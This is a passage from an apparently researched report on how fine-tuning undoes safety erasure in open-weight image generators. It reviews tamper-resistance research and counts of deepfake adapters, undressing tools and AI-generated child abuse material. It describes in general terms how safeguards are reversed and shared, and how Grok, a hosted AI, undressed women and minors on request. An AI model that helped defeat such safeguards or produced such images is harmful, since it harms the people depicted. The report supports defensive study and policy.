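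Other researchers have found the same problem. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took models that leading methods had made safer and fine-tuned them on only benign pictures. The models became almost as harmful as they had been before erasure. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) distinguishes this from the ordinary forgetting that fine-tuning causes, because the models relearned exactly the behaviour their developers had suppressed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sums up this and similar work by saying that erased concepts are often suppressed rather than removed.

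### Why a small edit is easy to undo

Erasure makes small changes to the weights of a model that has already learned the concept. Most of what the model learned remains, including much that is closely related to the erased concept. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that can still draw skin after nudity is erased, which makes nudity easier to relearn.

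Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for a mathematical explanation in a simplified diffusion model, one whose prediction is just a matrix multiplied by the noisy picture. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the directions that represent the erased concept and $\mathcal{S}$ the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. They assume the erasure was perfect, so the matrix has nothing left in $\mathcal{C}$. The part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in $\mathcal{C}$ then has a size of at least

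$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}$$

The gradient sets the direction and size of each change to the weights. $\gamma$ measures how much the two sets of directions overlap. $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the picture at step $t$, so the effect is strongest when the picture is mostly noise.

Suppose one update to the weights has a length of 1 and lies at about 84 degrees, nearly a right angle, to the concept's direction. Its component along that direction is the cosine of the angle, about 0.1. One such update does little, but 50 pointing the same way move the weights about 5 units back towards the concept. The paper also shows that even a weak push can have a large effect in directions where the training pictures vary little.

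Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some re-emergence is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning directions overlap with the concept at all. Their formula doesn't quite establish this, because it uses the smallest overlap among those directions. If even one direction is at right angles to the concept, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The researchers also don't know whether the analysis extends to real, nonlinear networks. The analysis shows how harmless training could restore a concept, but it cannot predict how much of the concept will return.

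Research on language models suggests another cause. According to the theory of elasticity, as described in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a dataset influences a model in proportion to the dataset's size. Developers use far more data for a language model's initial training than for its safety training, so further training tends to return the model to its original behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) links narrower safety training to a stronger rebound and suggests that lasting safety may require more than surface-level change. Image models may not follow quite the same pattern, since Unified Concept Editing makes one of the narrowest edits but was the least affected by harmless fine-tuning.

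The original Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours to train. An ordinary adaptation usually takes between minutes and a few hours on one GPU, roughly 100,000 times less. Erasure is a similarly small edit that leaves most of the original training in place, so a user who wants the concept back does not have to repeat that training.

### Immunising a model

Researchers have tried to make erasure last through tamper-resistant training. They simulate the fine-tuning a user might later do, measure how much unsafe behaviour would result, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

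Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, wrote this as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_1, c; \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L(x_2, c; \theta, \phi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will release, and $\phi$ for the weights a user would train, such as an adapter. The concept to block is $c$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are separate batches of pictures that show it. $L$ is the usual noise-prediction error. On the lower level, a simulated user adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the error as far as possible. On the upper level, the developer chooses $\theta$ so that the error stays high even after the user has finished, which makes the released model a bad starting point for learning that concept.

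Zheng and Yeh simulated one step of the user's training before each adjustment, because running the training to the end every time would take far too long. Each simulated step continued from where the previous one had stopped. Zheng and Yeh changed only the cross-attention layers.

The first test of IMMA used ten models, each with one kind of object removed by Erased Stable Diffusion. A short round of LoRA training raised average recognition of the erased object from 1.3% to 45.5% without IMMA, but only to 2.2% with it. For parachutes, recognition after training was 91% without IMMA and zero with it.

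IMMA also made the model worse at generating other objects. Average recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. In the model that blocked garbage trucks, it fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Few people would choose that model as a general-purpose image generator. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge the loss as a limitation.

The protection was weaker for nudity. After Zheng and Yeh retrained a model from which nudity had been erased, it produced 60% less detected nudity than the original Stable Diffusion if they had not used IMMA, and 80% less if they had. IMMA therefore halved the remaining detected nudity.

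Zheng and Yeh also tried to stop models from learning new subjects, such as a particular purse or chair. They tested IMMA against three training methods: textual inversion, DreamBooth (which fine-tunes the model's own weights on a few pictures of a subject) and DreamBooth with a LoRA adapter. On one measure, IMMA reduced the resemblance to the real object by 37% for textual inversion, 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA and only 12% for DreamBooth alone. For two of the ten objects, DreamBooth learned the subject better from the immunised model than from the ordinary one.

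These tests covered several training methods but only a small amount of training. In the experiments on erased concepts, Zheng and Yeh tracked results over 20 passes through a small set of pictures. Their main experiments also blocked one concept at a time, whereas a developer releasing a model publicly would need to block many.

### Using forgetting as a defence

A neural network trained on a new task often loses its ability to do an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it. In *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to use it as a safeguard by pushing the model's representations of harmful and ordinary pictures so far apart that learning harmful pictures would become a new task.

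One version of the method changed the compressed image that the model should aim for when the prompt is harmful. The other shifted the noise added to harmful images during training. Both kept harmful images close together and away from ordinary ones, and also trained on ordinary images so that the model would not forget how to generate them.

The clearest results come from models already made safer with Erased Stable Diffusion. Automatic classifiers flagged 25% of the pictures that one such model produced from sexual prompts. A brief round of malicious fine-tuning raised this to 34%, nearly halfway to the 44% for the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Pan and colleagues reinforced the model with each of their two methods before the same fine-tuning, the classifiers flagged 19% and 20% of its pictures afterwards, slightly fewer than before the fine-tuning. Results for violence were similar.

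The percentages may be unreliable. Three people also judged pictures from the unprotected model and rated just over 2% harmful, whereas the classifiers had flagged 44%. Each score came from only 100 prompts. The difference between reinforced and unreinforced models is more informative than either model's score alone.

The defence also made ordinary pictures worse. The original model had an FID of 14.44, while the reinforced one had 19.39 before malicious fine-tuning and 23.09 after it. A stronger version kept the share of flagged pictures at or below 4% throughout its test, but its FID was already 30.15 before any attack.

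Pan and colleagues used 20 steps of malicious fine-tuning in their main experiments, up to 100 in another, and 200 for the stronger version. Resistance to 200 steps is little evidence that a model would resist 2,000 or 20,000, which are still few compared with the 1.4 million steps used to train version 2.0.

In one test, measured harmfulness dropped suddenly after about 80 steps, and picture quality declined too. Pan and colleagues saw this as possible evidence of catastrophic forgetting but found it counterintuitive and said it needed further study. Li and colleagues later tested the method and reported that it improved only slightly on existing erasure methods and noticeably reduced the quality of harmless pictures.

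### ResAlign

Li and colleagues thought that earlier methods failed because they made a model safe only at one exact setting of its weights. Nearby settings could still be unsafe, and even harmless fine-tuning might move the model into one of them. Their own method, ResAlign, looks for weights that are safe and also have safe neighbours. It minimises

$$H(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\bigl[H(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - H(\theta)\bigr]$$

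$H(\theta)$ measures how harmful the released model is, and $R(\theta)$ measures how far its ordinary pictures have drifted from the original model's. $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after simulated fine-tuning, so the bracket measures how much harmfulness fine-tuning brings back. The developer sets the importance of the second and third terms through $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 0.1 for harmfulness on release and 0.7 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 0.2 and 0.3. A would rank better under ordinary erasure. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and both models generate ordinary images equally well, A's ResAlign score is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 and B's is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, so B would rank better.

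To improve $\theta$, the software has to know how a small change in the released weights would affect the fine-tuned ones. Tracing this through every step of the simulated training would take too much memory. Li and colleagues instead assumed that fine-tuning ends near where it began, and approximated its result as

$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

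The first term is the user's own training error. The second penalizes moving away from the released weights, and a larger $\gamma$ weakens the penalty. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the overlap in the previous formula. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.

A model with a single weight shows what this assumption does. Let the user's error be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta' - 1)^2$, so the user's data favour a weight of 1, and suppose that weights near 1 are unsafe. The formula gives

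$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \frac{\gamma + \theta}{\gamma + 1}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a model released at 0 ends up at 0.5 after fine-tuning, while one released at −1 ends up at 0, which is much safer. With $\gamma = 99$, which corresponds to a user who trains for much longer, the two models end up at 0.99 and 0.98, so the starting point makes almost no difference. A real network is more complicated and may settle somewhere else entirely, but the example shows why a defence designed around short fine-tuning may not hold against long fine-tuning.

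ResAlign also varies the simulated user's pictures, training method and settings, so that the protection does not depend on predicting what a real user will choose. Li and colleagues report that it kept several diffusion models safer than earlier methods did, across many datasets and fine-tuning methods. They say it remained effective when the fine-tuning data included some harmful pictures, and against attacks designed to defeat it.

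These tests are broader than those of IMMA or Pan and colleagues. In the comparison by Komaei Koma and colleagues, one version of ResAlign did little damage to composition. The case for ResAlign is strongest for users who fine-tune with good intentions, because they typically make small changes to a model they already like, and its mathematics assumes small changes.

*GIFT* (2025) is another method for immunising diffusion models against malicious fine-tuning while preserving safe concepts. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can reverse leading erasure methods that rely on fine-tuning, and proposes an alternative based on memorisation. Despite its title, the paper reports greater robustness rather than irreversibility.

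### Newer methods and the meaning of "robust"

Several 2026 papers on erasure claim robustness, but mostly against prompts. *AEGIS* (2026) defines robustness as resistance to the return of an erased concept, even when a prompt describes something closely related. Its method targets the centre of the class of related meanings, instead of replacing the concept with a fixed safe substitute, so that variants of the erased prompt also fail. *VisualErase* (2026) also treats robustness as resistance to alternative prompts, and concludes that a method must remove the model's way of drawing a concept, not only the words that trigger it.

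Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found that the parts of a network most responsible for a concept do not stay the same during erasure. Earlier methods identified those parts only once, at the start. The researchers identified them again at every step, which made the success rate of attacks up to 14 times lower than with other methods, with almost no loss of picture quality. They tested both fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence. *HOSE* (2026) reports strong resistance to one prompt-based attack for violent content but only limited resistance for nudity.

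These results matter to a company that runs a model for customers who can only send prompts, but they matter less for self-hosted models. Gao and colleagues found that malicious fine-tuning could restore erased concepts even in models built to resist hostile prompts. Unified Concept Editing, by contrast, held up well under harmless fine-tuning but not against a determined search for the erased concept. Developers who call an erased model robust therefore need to specify which of these threats it resists.

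### Whether raising the cost is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard and that resistance to it can only make this more difficult. In principle, their view is hard to dispute, because someone with unlimited data and computing power could train a new model from scratch, whatever the properties of the released weights.

But "enough" could mean one hour or 150,000. A safeguard that took 1,000 hours to undo would fail Casper and colleagues' test but still be far better than anything available for Stable Diffusion today. None of the experiments described here trained long enough to show when the best defences fail, so the evidence does not show how much harder they make circumvention.

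The argument for making erasure harder to undo is that most people are not determined attackers. Some users do not want unsafe pictures at all, and a defence against such content returning by accident is useful to them even if an expert could defeat it. Others might be curious but unwilling to spend days on the problem. Some of them would probably give up, although these studies tested models and did not measure how many people the extra work deters.

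A user also has alternatives to retraining the protected model. What matters is the cheapest one:

$$\text{cost to the user} = \min(C_{\text{retrain}},\, C_{\text{scratch}},\, C_{\text{other}})$$

Here $C_{\text{retrain}}$ is the cost of undoing the safeguard, $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is the cost of training a new model, and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of finding another model that already does what the user wants. Tamper-resistant training raises only $C_{\text{retrain}}$. For explicit pictures, $C_{\text{other}}$ is close to zero because early versions of Stable Diffusion still circulate. Tamper resistance would deter people more if the protected model could do something that no unprotected model could.

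### One adapter, many users

Sharing weakens the argument from cost even when there is no unprotected alternative. A user who undoes a safeguard can save the result as an adapter or a complete model and pass it on. If one person spends $C$ hours on the work and $n$ people use the result, the average cost per person is

$$\frac{C}{n} + d$$

where $d$ is the time it takes to find and download the file.

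If 10,000 people want a blocked capability and a new defence raises the time needed to restore it from 1 hour to 100, perhaps only five of them will do the work. If everyone had to work alone, the defence would stop the other 9,995. But if one of the five publishes an adapter, the 100 hours average out to 36 seconds per person, plus the download. The defence therefore has to deter the most determined person willing to share, who may be far more patient than the average user.

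Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they describe a growing precedent for sharing models modified for harmful uses.

Making erasure harder to reverse still has some effect. An adapter works only with models of a compatible design, so someone may have to repeat the work for a new protected model. Some of the people able to do this may not want to publish the result. Until someone does, people who rely on shared files can't restore the capability.

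The sharing argument is also weaker for pictures of a particular private person. A single shared adapter can restore a general concept such as nudity for everyone, but an adapter trained on one person's face cannot be used to target someone else, so an abuser has to train a new one for each victim. A model that resisted this kind of training could prevent harm, but existing methods are poorly suited to the task. IMMA needs pictures of whatever it is meant to block, and a developer cannot collect photographs of every person who might become a target.

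## Modified models in circulation and the harm recorded

One person can restore a blocked capability and share the file, so it matters how many modified models are already available to download. Researchers have counted these models on public hosting sites, while child protection organisations have counted the abusive pictures and reports that reach them. These counts are hard to connect because a download page doesn't show what pictures people make with a model, and users can remove any record of the model from a picture.

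### From developers to users

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes the supply chain for open-weight video generators that can produce intimate pictures of real people. Tens of developers release models, and tens of hosting sites distribute them. Thousands of people modify the models and upload their versions, which others can modify again. Hundreds of applications use these models, and millions of people use the applications or run a model themselves.

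These sizes are rough, and the chain for still pictures may differ, but the hosting sites include Civitai and Hugging Face, which also distribute Stable Diffusion. Many people at the end of the chain upload a photograph to an application whose operator runs the model, so they never install one themselves.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured one part of this supply, models adapted to depict a particular real person. They collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged as showing a celebrity. They also labelled by hand 15,349 of the more widely used variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. Flux is an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

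The researchers found almost 35,000 of these deepfake models, most of them LoRA adapters and nearly all on Civitai. People had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that the women had agreed. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

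Fifteen million downloads of 35,000 models is an average of about 430 per model. This average is a poor guide to how many people were involved, because one person may download many files and never use some of them. It is an even poorer guide to how many pictures were made, because a single file can produce any number of them.

Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons. They judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description, many of which indicated sexual intent. Civitai prohibited sexually explicit pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave out sexual terms. The count also excludes models shared in private groups. But a model of an actor can produce a harmless parody as easily as an explicit picture, so the 35,000 models were not necessarily all made for sexual abuse.

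The study also shows that uploads of deepfake models accelerated after Flux was released, even though Stable Diffusion had already been available for two years. People who wanted to make deepfakes with Flux had to create new adapters, and they evidently did so quickly.

### Undressing tools on a hosting site

Hugging Face lets its members publish small applications, called Spaces, that anyone can use for free in a web browser without installing a model. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study from the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined whether these applications had safeguards, whether the models behind them would undress a person in an image, and whether people asked for this.

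Researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had a language model search the code of those that produced pictures or video for safeguards. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Those that did check the output usually relied on Stable Diffusion's original image filter, despite its known gaps. The audit covered only code written by the Spaces' developers, so it would have missed any checks that Hugging Face applied elsewhere.

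The researchers then identified the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked directly for an undressed version. Seven complied. One request per model is a very small test, but a model that complies with a direct request has no effective safeguard against it.

To measure demand, Bouchaud and Semenzin published decoy image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the decoys collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified about 790 of them (73%) as sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. The researchers checked a sample of the classifications by hand.

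About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable public figures. Most of the people in the pictures were unknown, and the researchers could not tell how many were real. By contrast, many of the deepfake models on Civitai depict celebrities. Many strangers can use an adapter of a famous person, but someone targeting an acquaintance does not need one and can upload a photograph to an editing model instead.

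Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the decoys as sexual. Spaces that are advertised as sexual probably receive a higher share. But 73% could be too high for image editors in general. Someone who wants to remove a background can choose from many well-known tools, while someone whose requests those tools have blocked may try one unfamiliar service after another. The decoys also never worked, so a user could reword a request and add several entries to the count. The researchers stored no information that would identify users, so the number of people who sent the requests is unknown.

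These Spaces may use models with open weights, but they are hosted on Hugging Face's computers, and either the company or a Space's author could add a filter that visitors cannot remove. The findings therefore show what happens when a hosting provider does little checking, which is a different problem from self-hosting.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The most careful counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts may legally view suspected material. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the IWF reported assessing 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most extreme category under British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that did not involve AI.

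The total rose much less than the number of videos. The IWF's announcement, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), reports a 14% increase over 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about 7,040. Subtracting the videos shows that still images fell by roughly a third, from about 7,030 in 2024 to 4,586 in 2025. Digital Trends' *AI-generated child abuse images are surging* (2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026, already about 40% more than in all of 2025.

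Stable Diffusion normally produces still images, so the jump in videos probably reflects newer video generators more than any change to Stable Diffusion. The IWF does not break down its totals by the model used.

AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). About one report in 640 involved realistic AI-generated material. A single report can lead to many pictures, so 491 reports can account for 8,029 images and videos.

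These figures count the AI-generated abuse material that analysts found, received and confirmed. They depend partly on where the analysts looked and do not estimate how much exists. Much of the material stays on private computers or moves through encrypted channels, where the IWF cannot see it. Analysts may also mistake realistic AI pictures for photographs. They sometimes recognise a picture as artificial only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened.

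In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the IWF notes that some children appear repeatedly and that some creators make large sets showing the same child, so the number of pictures does not show how many children are depicted either.

Children's own reports are a smaller but more direct measure. The British service Report Remove helps people under 18 get sexual pictures of themselves taken down. Digital Trends reports that the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had doctored their pictures, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF explains in *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* that this category includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

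### Counts of the models themselves

Three sources also give numbers for the models that offenders use. The IWF found 202 models on one dark web forum in December 2025, including some that could reproduce the likenesses of identified abuse victims. A paper by Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, cites an INTERPOL group's research, which found hundreds of adapters and models mentioned in offenders' discussions. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the child safety expert Rebecca Portnoff told Bloomberg that offenders were using more than 500 open models for CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier.

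These numbers overlap and cannot be added. The IWF counted files on offer in one place, while the INTERPOL group counted names that people mentioned. Portnoff's figure is the broadest, but Tangermann's account of it does not separate base models from modified versions, and one base model can have thousands of variants. Some of the growth may come from investigators searching harder, but a rise from about ten to 500 is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

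A model trained on a real victim's pictures harms that person directly. The IWF describes a survivor it calls Olivia, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained adapters on those pictures and distributed the adapters for free. A developer's safeguards do little in such a case, because offenders supplied everything the model needed to learn about her.

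The IWF rejects the argument that entirely synthetic material has no victim and might give potential offenders a substitute for real abuse imagery. It says there is no evidence for the substitution effect, and cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44% said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child. The survey relied on self-reports and covered abuse material in general, so it cannot show the effect of AI-generated material, but claims of a protective effect have even less support. When a picture depicts a real child, that child is a victim whether or not viewers offend in person.

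### The 1.5 million reports to NCMEC

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, the largest number in public discussion. Most of the 2025 reports did not concern AI-generated abuse material, although Tangermann describes them that way.

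NCMEC's own breakdown, in *Generative AI (GAI)*, gives minimum figures for each kind of report:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
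| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved in an unknown way | 133,000 |

The first two rows make up about 74% of the 1.5 million. They come from companies checking pictures before training a model on them, which LAION should have done more thoroughly with its dataset. A rise in this number may mean that companies are checking more carefully, and the number does not measure how many pictures people have generated.

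Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion over Amazon's reports to a single box labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form. A company could tick it because a user had generated abuse material, because someone had typed a prompt asking for it, or because a scan had found an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025, companies filed 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers presented the total as a huge volume of AI-generated imagery, and the public was misled for months before the meaning of Amazon's reports became clear.

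Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It also said that it had set its scanning software to flag even doubtful matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Many of the reports may therefore not have involved abuse material. Pfefferkorn criticises NCMEC for the ambiguous form and Amazon for sending so many reports with almost no detail. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its system but that companies decide how much to disclose.

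Without the training-data reports, the 2025 total is still far higher than the year before. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports involving offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material. This is the sum of the three user rows in the table. Four-fifths of these reports, 145,000, involved users applying AI to an existing abuse file without a prompt, and it is unclear from NCMEC's description whether a new picture resulted each time. Only 7,000 reports, under half a percent of the 1.5 million, clearly concern AI-generated material that a user had made or possessed.

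That number is probably too low, because companies often fail to label what they report. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 submitted images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled just over 11,000. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 victims of such material. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

Clubic's *Les signalements de contenus pédocriminels liés à l'IA ont bondi* reports an analysis by Childlight, a child safety institute in Edinburgh, which counted more than 400,000 AI-related reports from companies in 2025. That is close to NCMEC's total excluding Amazon's reports. Childlight's director of data attributed part of the increase in reports to better detection and reporting.

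### How much open weights add

None of these counts shows how much harm would disappear if developers stopped publishing weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging such questions by marginal risk, the harm that open-weight models add beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older technology.

To apply the test, an analyst specifies the threat, then establishes how serious it was without open models and how well existing defences dealt with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models made the threat worse, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues examined research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish how much risk open models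 add.

For a single kind of abuse, the idea can be written as

$$M = H\,(1 - s)$$

where $H$ is the harm people do with open-weight models and $s$ is the share of it that they would have done anyway by other means. If offenders make 1,000 pictures with open models and would have made 800 of them with other tools, the marginal harm is 200 pictures. If they would have made only 100 of them, it is 900. Counting pictures more accurately would improve the estimate of $H$, but not of $s$, which nobody has measured.

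The share is above zero, because people made sexual forgeries before image generators existed, using Photoshop, as Hawkins and colleagues point out. Each picture took some skill and time, though, so people would not necessarily have made as many with the older methods.

### Which tools offenders choose

The best evidence that open weights matter comes from communities that produce CSAM. Europol's paper, which the EU's Council has partly released, summarises what police have learned from dark web forums. Offenders mostly ran the models through two graphical interfaces, ComfyUI and AUTOMATIC1111's, though use of the latter was declining. Their most popular base models were Flux and two versions of Stable Diffusion, one from 2022. They generally used fine-tuned versions of these models rather than the original releases.

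These are also among the most popular tools with everyone else, so the ranking alone does not show that they especially appeal to offenders. The forums' rules are better evidence of that. One forum devoted to AI-generated abuse material had more than 165,000 registered accounts in March 2026, though some people may have had several. It prohibited requests for online generators, and its members advised one another to run models only on their own machines.

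The IWF reports the same preference and calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM". Its analysts saw forum members warn against hosted services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, and some forums ban people for using them. The members feared that a company would keep records and that police could trace them. For these offenders, the lack of a provider is a main reason for choosing open-source systems.

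This evidence comes from anonymous forums, so it is biased toward people who value anonymity. Someone who uses a website to make a fake nude image of a classmate does not need advice from these forums and is unlikely to appear on them.

NCMEC's data has the opposite bias. Companies sent more than 99% of the reports it received in 2025, and they cannot see what people do on their own machines. The 30,000 attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file show that many people use services that can detect them. This figure cannot be meaningfully compared with the number of offenders running models at home, because NCMEC learns of those offenders only after they share something or get caught.

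### Grok and other hosted systems

In early 2026 a hosted system, Grok, produced such pictures on a very large scale. Grok is the AI assistant built into the social network X, and it runs on servers its owner controls. X users asked it to undress women in photographs, some of them minors. In *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026), The Independent reported an analysis by AI Forensics of tens of thousands of Grok-generated pictures. According to the newspaper, more than half of the AI-generated images on X showed adults or children with their clothes digitally removed.

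That share describes only the Grok pictures that analysts could collect from X, where people posted requests in public and saw others doing the same. But the episode shows that a user needs neither weights nor technical skill if a company offers the capability to everyone. Open-weight models played no part in it, so none of this harm would count towards $H$.

Grok still had a provider that could correct it. Clubic reports that after the outcry, xAI changed Grok to prevent it from undressing real people. In October 2026, however, Tangermann wrote that Grok's owner was still failing to stop abuse material made with its models. A provider can enforce a safeguard, but whether it does so depends on its priorities and on outside pressure.

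The distinction between open and hosted systems is also less clear in practice than in debate, because many undressing applications are hosted services built on open-weight models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* shows this for video. A teenager who uploads a photograph to one of these applications never handles the weights, but the application might not exist without them. Its operator could perhaps have rented access to a closed model instead, but that model's provider could then have cut off the application and all its users at once.

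The evidence suggests that $s$ varies widely among offenders. It is probably low for members of the forums, who avoid hosted services on principle. If open weights had never existed, some of them would have used hosted tools anyway, but they would have risked detection, which is itself a reduction in harm. $s$ is probably much higher for people who want a quick picture of someone they know. Grok met that demand, and other websites compete to meet it.

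A new open-weight model can add to what offenders are able to do, even though withholding it would not take away the models they already have. Europol attributes the rapid development of AI-generated abuse material primarily to improvements in open base models, and Hawkins and colleagues saw the supply of deepfake models grow faster after the release of Flux. The IWF estimates that open models trail commercial ones by several months and warns that the gap is narrowing.

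### The case for open weights

Defenders of open models also point to their benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread the power to decide what a model may do beyond a few companies. They also expect more innovation, faster scientific research, greater transparency, and less dependence on a handful of similar models. Hawkins and colleagues list architecture, animation, education and advertising among the uses of image generators, and note that developers value being able to adapt open models on their own machines. The IWF, despite its findings, accepts that open-source technology supports legitimate research.

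Running a model at home also protects the privacy of ordinary users. A doctor working with patients' scans, or a couple making consensual private pictures of themselves, may have good reasons not to send anything to a company. Offenders get the same privacy, and no technical measure available today can deny it to them while preserving it for everyone else.

Safety research is perhaps the best-documented benefit of Stable Diffusion's public release. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of image safeguards comes from studying Stable Diffusion's code and weights, and some of that knowledge would also help a company protect a closed model.

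Critics can reply that research does not require publishing the weights publicly. If Stability AI had stopped at its limited release to researchers, those researchers could have done much of the same work. However, the model might have leaked, and artists and programmers without an institution would not have had authorized access.

The benefits also depend on some files more than others. An architect who uses Stable Diffusion loses nothing if a hosting site removes an adapter for depicting a woman without her consent. Most of what Hawkins and colleagues counted consists of adapters like this, so one can defend the release of base models without defending the distribution of these adapters. The difficulty is technical, because the freedom to fine-tune a base model for a legitimate purpose also allows someone to make such an adapter.

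Even a precise estimate of marginal risk would not settle the disagreement about values. Artists, researchers and companies receive most of the benefits, while women and children who never chose to use the technology suffer most of the recorded harm. Someone who weighs the total benefits against the total harm may reach a different conclusion from someone who thinks no amount of convenience for one group can justify the sexual exploitation of another.

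## Controls that remain: hosting sites, audits and law

A hosting site can remove an adapter made to depict a woman without her consent and still offer Stable Diffusion to everyone else, but removal does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Courts can still punish people for what they keep or publish, and can order a developer to pay for harm its model made possible.

### What hosting sites allow

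Civitai opened in 2022 and had three million registered users a year later. For its first few years, it prohibited sexually explicit pictures of real people but allowed models that could depict them. This is why Hawkins and colleagues found tens of thousands of such models there.

Much of the pressure to change came from companies Civitai depended on. In December 2023 OctoML, which supplied its computing power, stopped working with Civitai after concerns that users were generating images that could count as child pornography. In spring 2025 payment companies objected to explicit content on the site. Civitai tightened its rules in April. In May it lost its card processor and banned all models and pictures of real people, a ban it attributed partly to new laws in the United States and Europe.

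Civitai's ban on models of real people affected those who wanted a ready-made model of a celebrity and would not have trained one themselves. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is far fewer than the almost 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had found, so the ban probably made these models harder to get, although nobody has counted the ones people exchange privately.

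Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Enforcing this policy requires looking for violations, but AI Forensics found hardly any safeguards in the applications it examined on the site. Civitai relies on users and outside organisations to report harmful uploaded models, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), and people may have downloaded the models before they are reported.

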